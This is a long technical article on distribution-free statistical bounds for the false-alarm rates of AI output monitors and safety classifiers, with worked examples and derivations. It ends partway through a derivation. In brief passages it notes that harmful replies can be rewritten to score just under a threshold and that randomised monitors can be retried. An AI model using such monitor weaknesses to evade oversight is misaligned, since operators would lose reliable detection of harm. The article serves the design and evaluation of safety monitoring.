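# Distribution-free bounds on false-alarm rates for AI output monitors

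## What a guaranteed false-alarm rate says

An AI output monitor scores what an AI system produces and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers run them on chatbots and on agents (models that carry out tasks over several steps, often with tools). An alarm may stop a reply, send it to a slower and better classifier, or put it in front of a human reviewer. False alarms block or delay harmless replies or waste a reviewer's time, so operators want to limit how often they happen. A distribution-free bound is a mathematical limit on the false-alarm rate that holds however the scores are distributed.

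An output monitor can be a classifier that reads each chatbot reply and gives it a harm score between 0 and 1, with higher scores being more suspicious. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.8, and the monitor flags every reply that scores at or above it. A reply is benign if it is harmless according to the chosen ground truth, such as the judgment of a panel of human raters.

### The threshold and its two errors

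The false-alarm rate is the probability that the monitor flags a benign reply. Statisticians also call it the false-positive rate or the type I error. The detection rate, or power, is the probability that the monitor flags a harmful one. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe what goes wrong on each side: false alarms interrupt users for no reason, and missed detections give the operator a false sense of security. (Their scores run the other way, with high meaning safe, so their monitor fires when the score drops below the threshold. The two error rates mean the same thing.)

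Raising the threshold can only shrink the set of flagged replies, so it reduces detection along with false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured this tradeoff on a related problem, using language models to score emails for phishing and spam. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the scorer, one threshold flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of phishing and spam. A stricter threshold on the same scores flagged 0.8% and caught 87.5%. The stricter threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms but doubled the share of phishing and spam that was missed, from 6.2% to 12.5%.

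A better classifier can improve the tradeoff between false alarms and missed detections, but changing the threshold cannot. The AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost every biology query, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely benign. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the classifier on new data. In its own testing, it saw about 85% fewer biology queries diverted to a weaker model. The company reports that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests.

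Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose the classifier threshold that minimised a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on a validation set, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary traffic. (Their monitors read the user's prompts, but the threshold rule also works for outputs.) This is a sensible way to balance the two errors, but it puts no ceiling on either. Alternatively, the operator can first fix the highest false-alarm rate they will accept, usually written α, and then take the lowest threshold that provably meets it.

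### How many of the alarms are false

The false-alarm rate is the share of benign replies that the monitor flags. Readers can easily confuse it with the share of alarms that are false, which is very different when harm is rare.

Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful, is then 0.01%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 benign replies. Even if it also catches all 100 harmful ones, only about 1% of its roughly 10,100 alarms are correct, so a reviewer would open about a hundred alarms to find each harmful reply.

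For a base rate π, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, reports this quantity because the precision that a monitor shows on a test set depends on how many harmful cases the test's builders happened to include. For the million replies it comes to this:

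| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right, if the monitor catches all 100 | The same, if it catches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% | 44% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% | 89% |

The last two columns hardly differ. As long as most flagged outputs are false alarms, better detection helps reviewers little, but cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold helps them a lot.

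The same arithmetic applies to detectors that look good on standard metrics. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked run outscores a randomly chosen clean one about 88% of the time. With the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alarms were correct when 2% of runs were attacks, or 12.2 false alarms for every true one. When 0.1% of runs were attacks, 0.4% of its alarms were correct. Both figures fit a detection rate only about four times the false-alarm rate, so at this threshold the detector would also flag roughly one clean run in five.

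In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it in shadow mode (scoring live queries without acting on the result) on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. They report a rate of 0.38% for the system's 2025 predecessor and say this limited how widely it could be deployed.

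The 0.05% includes every flag, including any correct ones, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, or 500 per million queries. A proof that the false-alarm rate was "at most 1%" would have been correct but useless to the people running this system, because 1% is twenty times the rate of all the flags they saw. For a monitor that blocks replies to ordinary users, a useful target must be around 0.1% or lower.

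The tolerable rate depends on what an alarm triggers. In the same system, a lightweight first-stage classifier passes about 5.5% of traffic to a more compute-intensive second stage. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation, and the user never notices.

It also depends on the alarm unit, the thing on which one alarm counts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model's deliberately cautious classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions. A session can hold many queries, and one trigger anywhere marks the whole of it, so this figure and the 0.05% of queries do not belong on one scale. (Alarms that pile up over the steps of a long task raise the same difficulty.)

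### What "distribution-free" removes and what it leaves

The textbook way to set a threshold is to assume that benign scores follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. Under a bell curve, 1% of benign scores would lie more than about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so an operator who wanted a 1% false-alarm rate would put the threshold there. But suppose 97% of benign replies score 0.05 and the other 3%, perhaps answers about cleaning products and medicine doses, score 0.9. The mean is about 0.076 and the standard deviation about 0.145, which puts the threshold near 0.41, and the monitor flags 3% of benign replies instead of the intended 1%.

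Real scores can be much closer to the lumpy case than to the bell. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for phishing probabilities, it gave only 11 distinct values across the whole email corpus, none of them between 0.3 and 0.7. A distribution-free method assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution, so its guarantee holds for lumpy, skewed and long-tailed scores. The guarantee also holds for a finite number of examples, not only in the limit of infinitely many.

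The methods still rely on other assumptions. Most of them learn the threshold from a calibration set of labelled outputs that the operator holds back. They usually assume that these outputs and the ones the monitor will score later are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but calibration replies from March and live replies from June may not be, because users and models change in between. The scorer must also stay fixed. Bista and colleagues require freezing it before calibration, and collecting and scoring a fresh calibration set after any update.

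The labels also have to be right, and the effect of a mistake depends on its direction. For example, an operator has 2,000 benign calibration replies and wants a threshold that about 1% of them exceed. If raters wrongly mark the 20 highest-scoring replies as harmful, a natural mistake because those replies look worst, the operator calibrates on the remaining 1,980 and leaves about 20 of those above the threshold. About 40 of the 2,000 benign replies then exceed it, so the true false-alarm rate is close to 2% instead of 1%, and the operator can't tell this from the calculation. If raters instead mark 20 harmful replies as benign, the threshold rises, which keeps false alarms under the target but makes the monitor miss more harm.

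Calibration emails can be unrepresentative even when every label is correct. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed-legitimate emails reach the operator through automatic clearance, analyst review or customer confirmation, and each route selects a different kind of email. They try to correct for this by sampling calibration emails to match the test emails on observable features, which helps only with the features someone thought to match.

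The guarantee also averages over all benign traffic, so the false-alarm rate for one kind of request can be much higher than the certified rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), on Anthropic's earlier system, reports false-positive rates on two sets of benign chemistry questions: 1.50% on those from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. If questions like those in GPQA made up 1% of benign traffic, they would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the overall rate. An operator could therefore truthfully certify a false-alarm rate of 1% while the monitor flags one in four questions from advanced chemistry students.

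### Two kinds of guarantee

An operator computes the threshold from one calibration set, and that threshold has a true false-alarm rate that nobody knows exactly. Another calibration set from the same source would have given a different threshold and a different rate, so "the rate is at most 1%" can mean two different things.

Under an average guarantee, the false-alarm rate is at most α on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. If 100 operators each drew their own calibration set from the same source and set α to 1%, the guarantee would still hold if fifty had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and fifty had 1.5%. An operator with one calibration set and one monitor could well be among the fifty at 1.5%.

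A high-probability guarantee adds a second number, δ, the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set that leaves the false-alarm rate above α. If δ is 5%, at most about five of the hundred operators should end up with a rate above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues call this the stronger guarantee for deployment, but say it requires a more conservative threshold and, typically, a larger calibration set. They suggest it for cases where a single violation would be serious and there are enough samples.

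Strictly speaking, neither promise implies the other. The high-probability version doesn't limit the false-alarm rates of the unlucky five, so in the worst case the average over all hundred could reach nearly 6%. With ordinary methods the unlucky rates are usually not far above the target, so it is fair in practice to call the high-probability version "stronger".

Both kinds of guarantee cover only false alarms. A monitor that never fires satisfies them all, because its false-alarm rate is zero. Bista and colleagues therefore state that their method does not guarantee detection, fairness between subgroups or savings in reviewers' time, and that an operator has to measure these.

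### True but useless, or no longer true

A bound can fail an operator in two ways, and the first is by being correct but too loose. Slack is the gap between the false-alarm rate a bound certifies and the rate that occurs. It means fewer false alarms than promised, but also more missed harm. In the email experiments, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the scorer and a target of 1%, the guaranteed threshold flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails and caught only 56.4% of the bad ones. A lower threshold, which Bista and colleagues had tuned on a validation set without any guarantee, flagged 1.5% of legitimate emails and caught 88.7% of the bad ones. Staying under the target reduced detection by 32 percentage points, and they call the result not deployable.

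The cause was the scorer, GPT-4o, which used only ten distinct values. This left very few places to put a threshold, and every one that met the target was very high on the scale. Running the model three times per email with some randomness and averaging the results raised the number of distinct scores to 105. The guaranteed threshold then flagged 0.5% of legitimate emails and caught 73.2% of the bad ones.

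Coarse scores probably also explain the false-alarm rates of the thresholds that had no guarantee. For Claude Sonnet 4, the threshold tuned on validation data for a 1% rate produced the 4.0% reported above. The threshold likely fell on a large block of emails with the same score, and the monitor flagged all of them. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, because the validation set's 1,705 legitimate emails were enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

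At the extreme, the bound is vacuous because it either permits no usable threshold or caps the false-alarm rate at 1, which is true of any rate. If a formula gives a threshold of 1.4 for a score that cannot exceed 1, the guarantee holds trivially because the monitor never fires.

The other failure is that an assumption breaks. The mathematics is still correct but no longer applies, so the false-alarm rate can be anything. This is harder to notice than slack, which an operator can see before launch by trying the threshold on labelled harmful examples. A mismatch between calibration and deployment doesn't show up in the calibration data, and live outputs arrive without labels.

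When harm is rare, the operator can check the guarantee without labels by measuring how often the monitor flags replies. If at most 0.01% of replies are harmful and the monitor flags 3% of all replies, nearly all of those flags are false, and a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1% has failed. This check works only after the monitor is live and the false alarms have happened, and it cannot show how much harm the monitor misses.

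## Thresholds set from a mean and a variance

An operator may have only summary statistics. For example, a company that sells a harm classifier might publish the mean and standard deviation of its scores on harmless traffic but keep the traffic private. The operator then has to choose a threshold from those two numbers. A family of old inequalities uses them to bound the false-alarm rate, whatever the score distribution.

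S is the score of a randomly chosen benign reply, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the running example has μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.05. If the monitor scores a reply at every step, S must be the most suspicious score in the reply, because Schirmer and colleagues count a false alarm when a safe sequence crosses the threshold at any step.

### The mean alone

Markov's inequality needs only the mean and the fact that scores are never negative:

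$$P(S \ge t) \le \frac{\mu}{t}.$$

To prove it, lower every score that is at least t to exactly t, and lower every other score to 0. The new scores have mean t × P(S ≥ t). No score went up, so this new mean is at most μ, and dividing by t gives the inequality. (Ville's inequality extends the result to the highest value that certain sequences of scores ever reach.)

To guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α with Markov's inequality, an operator needs μ/t ≤ α, so the lowest threshold is μ/α. In the example this is 0.4 for a target of 5% and 2 for 1%. No score reaches 2, so at a 1% target the monitor would never fire. In general the threshold is usable only if the benign mean is no larger than α.

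No other formula based on the mean alone can remove this limit. Suppose a share μ of benign replies score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is then μ, and every threshold above 0 and up to 1 flags exactly the share μ. An operator who knows only the mean can't rule out this distribution, so if the mean exceeds α, they can't certify any of these thresholds.

This condition is strict when the target is 0.1% or lower. A classifier that gives every harmless reply 0.01 and every harmful reply 0.9 makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. Yet its mean score on harmless replies is ten times too high for Markov's inequality to certify a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even at a threshold of 1.

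### Adding the variance

The benign scores of that perfect classifier have a standard deviation of zero, and Markov's inequality makes no use of this. Chebyshev's inequality does. It limits how often a score lands k or more standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, to 1/k². For false alarms only high scores matter, and Cantelli's inequality is the one-sided version:

$$P(S \ge \mu + k\sigma) \le \frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

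*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof. Let Z = (S − μ)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1. If Z ≥ k, then 1 + kZ ≥ 1 + k², so the square of (1 + kZ)/(1 + k²) is at least 1. That square is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the probability that it is at least 1 is no more than its mean. The mean of (1 + kZ)² is 1 + k², because the cross term 2kZ has mean 0. Dividing by (1 + k²)² shows that the probability that Z ≥ k is at most 1/(1 + k²).

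Setting 1/(1 + k²) equal to α and solving for k gives the threshold:

$$t = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}.$$

For a target of 1%, the square root is about 9.95, so the threshold is 0.02 + 9.95 × 0.05, or about 0.52. This threshold is usable, whereas Markov's inequality gave none. For a target of 0.1%, the square root is about 31.6 and the threshold is 1.60, which is above the top of the scale, so the monitor never fires. The lowest bound on the false-alarm rate that Cantelli's inequality gives here, with the threshold at the top of the scale, is about 0.26%.

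| Target rate | Markov | Cantelli | Cantelli, if scores have a single peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1% | none (2.0) | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 0.5% | none (4.0) | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| 0.1% | none (20) | none (1.60) | none (1.07) |

(The last column relies on an extra assumption about shape, which comes up below.)

When the target false-alarm rate α is small, Cantelli's inequality gives a usable threshold only if the standard deviation of benign scores is below roughly √α, which is about 0.03 for a target of 0.1% and 0.01 for a target of 0.01%. A few high benign scores can push the standard deviation past this limit. If one benign reply in a thousand scores near 1 and the rest score near 0, the standard deviation is already about 0.03.

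Markov's inequality still gives the tighter bound at low thresholds. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) gives the best possible bound for a quantity that can't be negative. It equals Markov's bound for thresholds between μ and μ + σ²/μ, and Cantelli's above that. In the example the switch comes at 0.145, where both inequalities limit the false-alarm rate to 13.8%. An operator with a stricter target can meet it at a lower threshold by using Cantelli's inequality.

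The certified false-alarm rate can be far above the real one. Suppose the benign scores follow a beta distribution (a standard family of smooth distributions on the interval from 0 to 1) with the same mean of 0.02 and standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold of 0.52 then flags about 0.03% of benign replies, roughly a thirtieth of the certified 1%. An operator who knew the distribution could have met the 1% limit with a threshold near 0.25. With the threshold at 0.52, the monitor misses every harmful reply that scores between 0.25 and 0.52.

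### Why two numbers can't give a lower threshold

No better inequality using only the mean and variance can remove this slack, because some distributions have none. Suppose 99% of benign replies score about 0.015 and the other 1% score 0.5175, the exact value of the Cantelli threshold. The mean is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the threshold flags exactly 1% of replies. If the operator lowered the threshold slightly, a similar two-point distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have a false-alarm rate above 1%. Ion and colleagues prove that for each threshold above the mean, only one distribution attains the bound, and it has two points.

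The failure at 0.1% has the same cause. If 0.26% of benign replies score 1 and the others score about 0.017, the mean and standard deviation are again 0.02 and 0.05. Any threshold low enough to flag any reply then flags at least 0.26% of benign replies.

A monitor could plausibly produce a distribution like this, since a classifier may give high scores to a small group of harmless requests, such as advanced chemistry questions, and low scores to everything else. The earlier example, in which 97% of benign replies scored 0.05 and 3% scored 0.9, is also a two-point distribution, and Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of exactly 3% for a threshold of 0.9. For a target of 1%, Cantelli's formula gives a threshold of 1.52, which is above the highest possible score. Unlike the bell-curve recipe, this shows the operator that the mean and variance alone can't certify a 1% false-alarm rate.

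To get a lower threshold, the operator therefore has to know more about the scores or change the monitor's rule for raising alarms.

One thing the operator might know is that the distribution has a single peak, with frequencies that rise up to some score and fall after it. For all but low thresholds, Ion and colleagues show that this assumption multiplies Cantelli's bound by 4/9. At a target of 1% the threshold in the example drops from 0.52 to 0.35. At 0.1% the formula gives 1.07, which is just out of reach. (The distribution that attains the bound at that level needs scores above 1, so a sharper result for scores with a ceiling may exist.)

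Language-model scores may not meet the assumption of a single peak. Under Ion and colleagues' definition, a single-peaked distribution can give positive probability to at most one exact value, so Claude Sonnet 4's email scores, which took 11 distinct values, would have violated it. An operator who has only a mean and a standard deviation can't check whether the assumption holds.

### Flagging at random

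Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, drop the requirement that the threshold be a fixed number. For each reply, the monitor draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if S ≥ U × t. A reply with score s below t then triggers an alarm with probability s/t. Averaged over benign replies,

$$P(S \ge Ut) = E\left[\min(S/t,\,1)\right] \le \frac{\mu}{t}.$$

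The bound is the same as in Markov's inequality, although the threshold U × t is almost always lower than t. If t is at least 1, the minimum is always S/t, so the false-alarm rate equals μ/t exactly.

In the example, Markov's threshold for a 1% target was 2, which no score can reach. Under the randomised rule, the monitor flags each reply with a probability equal to half its score. This gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, and the monitor catches a harmful reply scoring 0.9 with a probability of 45%. For a 0.1% target, the flagging probability falls to a twentieth of the score, and the chance of catching the same reply falls to 4.5%.

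Ramdas and Manole also randomise Cantelli's inequality, with better results. For the 1% target, the threshold varies at random between 0.015 and 0.52, so a reply that scores 0.9 always triggers an alarm. For the 0.1% target, where the ordinary Cantelli threshold was useless, a reply that scores 0.9 triggers an alarm about 31% of the time.

This is consistent with the argument from two-point distributions. If the benign scores are all either 0 or t, the randomised Markov rule never triggers an alarm at 0 and always triggers one at t, just as the fixed threshold does. Randomising helps only to the extent that the true distribution is less extreme than this worst case.

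An operator may not want such a monitor, because it could block a reply for one user and allow the same reply for another. A user whose harmful request fails can also send it again and hope for a better draw. Ramdas and Manole discuss a similar problem in statistics, where an analyst could redraw U until the result suits them. Averaging over many draws would address this, but they show that it loses the whole gain. Each draw yields a valid p-value (a measure of how surprising the score would be for a benign reply), and the average of many p-values is valid in general only after doubling. Since U averages one half, doubling gives the ordinary Markov inequality again.

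### A precedent in control engineering

Engineers who monitor industrial plants have already worked through this problem. A model of the plant predicts what each of p sensors should read, and a detector compares the predictions with the actual readings. It squares the discrepancies, rescales them by their known variances and correlations, and adds them to get a single number q. A large q suggests a fault or an attack. Engineers usually assume that the noise is Gaussian, which makes q follow a chi-squared distribution and gives an exact threshold.

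Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks*, drop the Gaussian assumption and keep only the first two moments of the discrepancies (their means, which are zero, and their variances and correlations). For a target false-alarm rate A, their threshold is

$$\frac{p}{A}.$$

They obtain this bound from a version of Chebyshev's inequality for several variables, for which *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality* (2013) gives a short derivation. The bound also follows directly from Markov's inequality. After rescaling, each of the p sensors contributes 1 to the mean of q, so the mean is p and the bound is p/A.

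With two sensors and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 40. Under Gaussian noise, the probability that q exceeds t is e^(−t/2), so the exact threshold is 5.99, and a threshold of 40 gives a true false-alarm rate of e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion.

In return, the operator gets protection against noise with heavy tails. Renganathan and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases with noise from a Student's t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian. They report that the Gaussian threshold raised false alarms in 29.81% of cases, and the threshold of 40 in 0.83%. Both figures look too high. For t-distributed discrepancies with the variances the detector assumes, the rates should be about 6% and nearer 0.1%, so the simulated noise was probably wider than intended. The direction of the result is still right, since the Gaussian threshold misses its 5% target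 even at the lower rate. At the Gaussian threshold of 5.99, Markov's inequality allows a false-alarm rate of up to 33%.

The high threshold also weakens security. An attacker who can rewrite the sensor readings can keep q just below the threshold without ever setting off an alarm. Because q is a sum of squares, raising the threshold from 5.99 to 40 lets the attacker push the readings about 2.6 times as far from the predicted values. The equivalent for an AI monitor is a harmful reply rewritten until it scores just under the threshold.

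A follow-up paper, *Higher-Order Moment-Based Anomaly Detection* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020), uses more moments of q to lower the threshold. The method generalises Markov's and Cantelli's inequalities. An alarm is a step function of q, equal to 0 below the threshold and 1 above it. Any curve that never falls below this step has a mean at least as large as the false-alarm rate. Markov's inequality uses the straight line q/t, and Cantelli's uses a parabola. An operator who knows the first k moments of q can compute the mean of any polynomial of degree k, and a computer can search for the polynomial that gives the lowest limit on the false-alarm rate.

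For two sensors, Gaussian noise and a target of 5%, they found:

| What the operator knows | Threshold | False-alarm rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of q | 40 | 0% |
| Mean and variance of q | 10.77 | 0.45% |
| First four moments of q | 9.13 | 1% |
| The full distribution | 5.99 | 5% |

The variance of q accounts for most of the improvement, and the next two moments add little. They add even less with heavier-tailed Laplacian noise, where the threshold fell from 39.83 with the mean alone to 17.23 with the variance and 16.54 with all four moments. An operator who can get only one number beyond the mean from a classifier vendor should therefore ask for the variance. Even with four moments, the actual false-alarm rate was a fifth of the permitted rate.

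Higher moments also take more data to estimate. Renganathan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling errors would affect the false-alarm rate, but they leave the question of how much data is needed to later work.

### The cost of estimating the moments

So far we have assumed that the mean and variance are known exactly. In practice we estimate them from a sample of benign replies, and the sample mean may be too low by chance.

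Hoeffding's inequality limits this error for independent scores between 0 and 1. *One Hundred Probability and Statistics Inequalities* (2021) lists a general form with a free parameter, and choosing the best value of that parameter gives a simple result. The probability that the average of n scores falls short of the true mean by h or more is at most e^(−2nh²). With confidence 1 − δ, therefore,

$$\mu \le \text{sample mean} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

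At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and the error term falls to 0.01 only when n reaches about 15,000. To meet a target of 1% using Markov's inequality, the whole right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so an operator with 15,000 benign replies would only just meet the target even if every reply scored 0. For a target of 0.1%, reducing the error term alone to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million replies.

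Hoeffding's inequality requires so many replies because it uses only the range of the scores. If the operator knew for certain that the standard deviation was 0.05, they could apply Cantelli's inequality to the sample average, and about 475 replies would be enough to reduce the error to 0.01 at the same confidence.

Usually they have to estimate the standard deviation too. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, warn that inserting estimates into Chebyshev's inequality as if they were exact can give unreliable results. They describe a correction, published by Saw and colleagues in 1984, that applies directly to the next score after N independent ones:

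$$P\left(|S_{N+1} - \bar{S}| \ge \lambda s\right) \le \frac{1}{N+1}\left\lfloor \frac{(N+1)(N^2 - 1 + N\lambda^2)}{N^2\lambda^2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the sample mean S̄ and the sample standard deviation s come from the first N scores and the brackets mean rounding down.

The correction is small. If 1,000 benign scores have a sample mean of 0.02 and a sample standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold for a 1% target is about 10.0 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.52, almost the same as with exact moments. With only 100 scores, it rises to 10.1 standard deviations, or about 0.53. These samples can be much smaller than the 15,000 replies above because Saw's inequality gives only an average guarantee, while Hoeffding's gives a high-probability guarantee for the estimate of the mean.

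*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a similar shortcut for Markov's inequality. It divides the new score by the average of all the scores, including the new one. If the new reply is benign and exchangeable with the calibration replies, this ratio has mean exactly 1, because the ratios for all n + 1 scores add up to n + 1 and have the same expected value. Statisticians call a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 an e-value. By Markov's inequality, the ratio reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so the operator needs no separate allowance for error in the mean. But the rule is loose because it relies on Markov's inequality. For a 1% target, the new score must be at least 100 times the average to raise an alarm. If the average is 0.02, that requires a score of at least 2, which is above the maximum possible score.

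An operator who holds the individual scores has less reason to use moments, because they can rank the scores instead. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) compares Markov's inequality, which controls the upper tail of e-values through a single moment, with ranked reference values, which estimate the tail directly. In the example with 100 scores, ranking lets the operator use the highest benign score as the threshold with the same average guarantee as Saw's inequality. The highest of 100 scores can never lie more than 9.9 sample standard deviations above their mean, so this threshold is always below the 10.1 that Saw's inequality requires, and usually far below.

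### The nearest cases in AI

Perhaps for this reason, no published AI output monitor seems to set its threshold from moments alone. Recent proposals for monitors with guaranteed false-alarm rates, such as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), use ranked benign scores instead.

*CENTRY* (2026) describes a system that tracks an AI model's risk rating over time and raises an alarm when the rating passes a threshold. It derives the false-alarm rate from a mean and a variance, but the result isn't distribution-free because it assumes that the underlying risk estimate follows a Gaussian distribution. With a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the false-alarm rate is 0.13% under that assumption, but without it the rate can be as high as 10%, by Cantelli's inequality.

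*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the distribution-free inequality to training an AI agent. The developer sets a limit on the cost of a run and an acceptable probability of exceeding it. Training must keep the mean cost, plus the standard deviation times the square-root factor from Cantelli's inequality, below that limit. A monitor's threshold is calculated with the same formula, but here the threshold is fixed and the agent's behaviour must change until the calculated value falls below it.

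In watermark detection, the mean is known and does not have to be estimated. A watermarked language model favours words from a secret random list that covers a fraction γ of its vocabulary, and a detector counts how many words of a suspect text are on the list. If the text was written without knowledge of the list, the expected count, averaged over the random choice of list, is exactly γ times the length of the text. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2023) combines this known mean with a concentration inequality related to Hoeffding's to bound the detector's false-alarm rate.

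The bound also depends on how repetitive the text is. If a text consists of one word repeated a hundred times, then either all hundred words are on the list, with probability γ, or none are. Markov's inequality is exact in this case, because the probability that the count reaches 100 equals the mean count, 100γ, divided by 100. With γ at one half, even the highest possible threshold flags such a text half the time.

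## A bound from the base rate: filtering text as it is generated

Bounds from a mean and a variance apply whatever the score means. If the score is a true probability of harm, an operator can certify much more, because the threshold then limits the share of flagged outputs that are harmless. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a probability to limit how often a safety filter interferes with harmless text.

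A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the filter computes a value, the probability that the finished text will be safe if the model continues as usual:

$$V_t = P(\text{finished text is safe} \mid \text{prompt and first } t \text{ tokens}).$$

Here, high values mean safe. The filter keeps the token if the value is at least c. Otherwise, it discards the token and draws another from the model.

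In one of their tests, a user asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town. Without the filter, the model warned that tampering with hydrants without permission is illegal, then gave a step-by-step guide. With the filter on, the reply was the same up to the word "permission", where the model wrote "authorization" instead and went on to advise against trying.

A false alarm happens when the model's own text would have ended up safe, but its value falls below c at some point during generation. Each text counts as at most one false alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first such fall, without replacing any text, would have the same false-alarm rate, so the bound applies to ordinary monitors as well as filters.

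### Martingales and Ville's inequality

A text can have hundreds of tokens, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. It is better to bound the sequence of values as a whole, because separate bounds for each token add up to a total that grows with the length of the text.

A martingale is a sequence of numbers in which the expected next number, given everything so far, equals the current one. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. V_t is a martingale while the model writes. If V_t is 0.8 and the model is equally likely to write either of two tokens next, the values after those tokens could be 0.9 and 0.7, but they have to average 0.8.

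In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved an inequality for any martingale M that starts at 1 and is never negative:

$$P(M_t \ge a \text{ at any time}) \le \frac{1}{a}.$$

A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however long they play. To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as they have $100. In a fair game no stopping rule can raise their expected wealth above $1, so Markov's inequality limits the chance that they end with $100 to 1%.

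### From the value to a bound on false alarms

The false-alarm rate concerns only safe texts, and among safe texts the value is not a martingale. It tends to rise, because tokens that make a safe outcome more likely are more common in safe texts. In the example, 56.25% of the safe texts continue with the token that leads to 0.9 and 43.75% with the other, so the average value rises from 0.8 to 0.8125.

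Among safe texts, the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, stay the same on average. They are 1/4 before the token and either 1/9 or 3/7 after it, and their average after it is 0.5625 × 1/9 + 0.4375 × 3/7 = 1/4. The same holds for any set of tokens. Restricting to safe texts multiplies each token's probability by V_t/V_{t−1}. Multiplying that factor by the new odds, (1 − V_t)/V_t, gives (1 − V_t)/V_{t−1}, and the average of this over all possible tokens is (1 − V_{t−1})/V_{t−1}, the old odds.

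Let p(X) be the probability that the model answers prompt X safely. Dividing the odds of harm by their starting level gives a sequence that starts at 1:

$$S_t = \frac{1-V_t}{V_t} \cdot \frac{p(X)}{1-p(X)}.$$

The value falls below c exactly when S_t rises above (1 − c)/c × p(X)/(1 − p(X)). By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens in a safe text is at most one divided by that number. Averaging over prompts gives the main theorem of Einbinder and colleagues:

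$$P(V_t < c \text{ at some } t \mid \text{safe}) \le \frac{c}{1-c} \; E\!\left[\frac{1-p(X)}{p(X)} \,\Big|\, \text{safe}\right].$$

(Their proof assumes that V_t never reaches 0 or 1. Once a text is certain to be safe, S_t drops to 0, so its expected value can fall. Ville's inequality still holds, because it only requires that the expected value never rises.)

### The average reduces to the base rate

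The average on the right looks hard to compute, since it seems to need p(X) for every prompt. Einbinder and colleagues leave it in this form, but it simplifies in one further step that they do not take. The average runs over the prompts behind safe texts, and each prompt turns up there in proportion to p(X). Weighting (1 − p(X))/p(X) by p(X) cancels the denominator and leaves 1 − p(X), the prompt's chance of harm. With π again standing for the base rate, the average comes to π/(1 − π), and so

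$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

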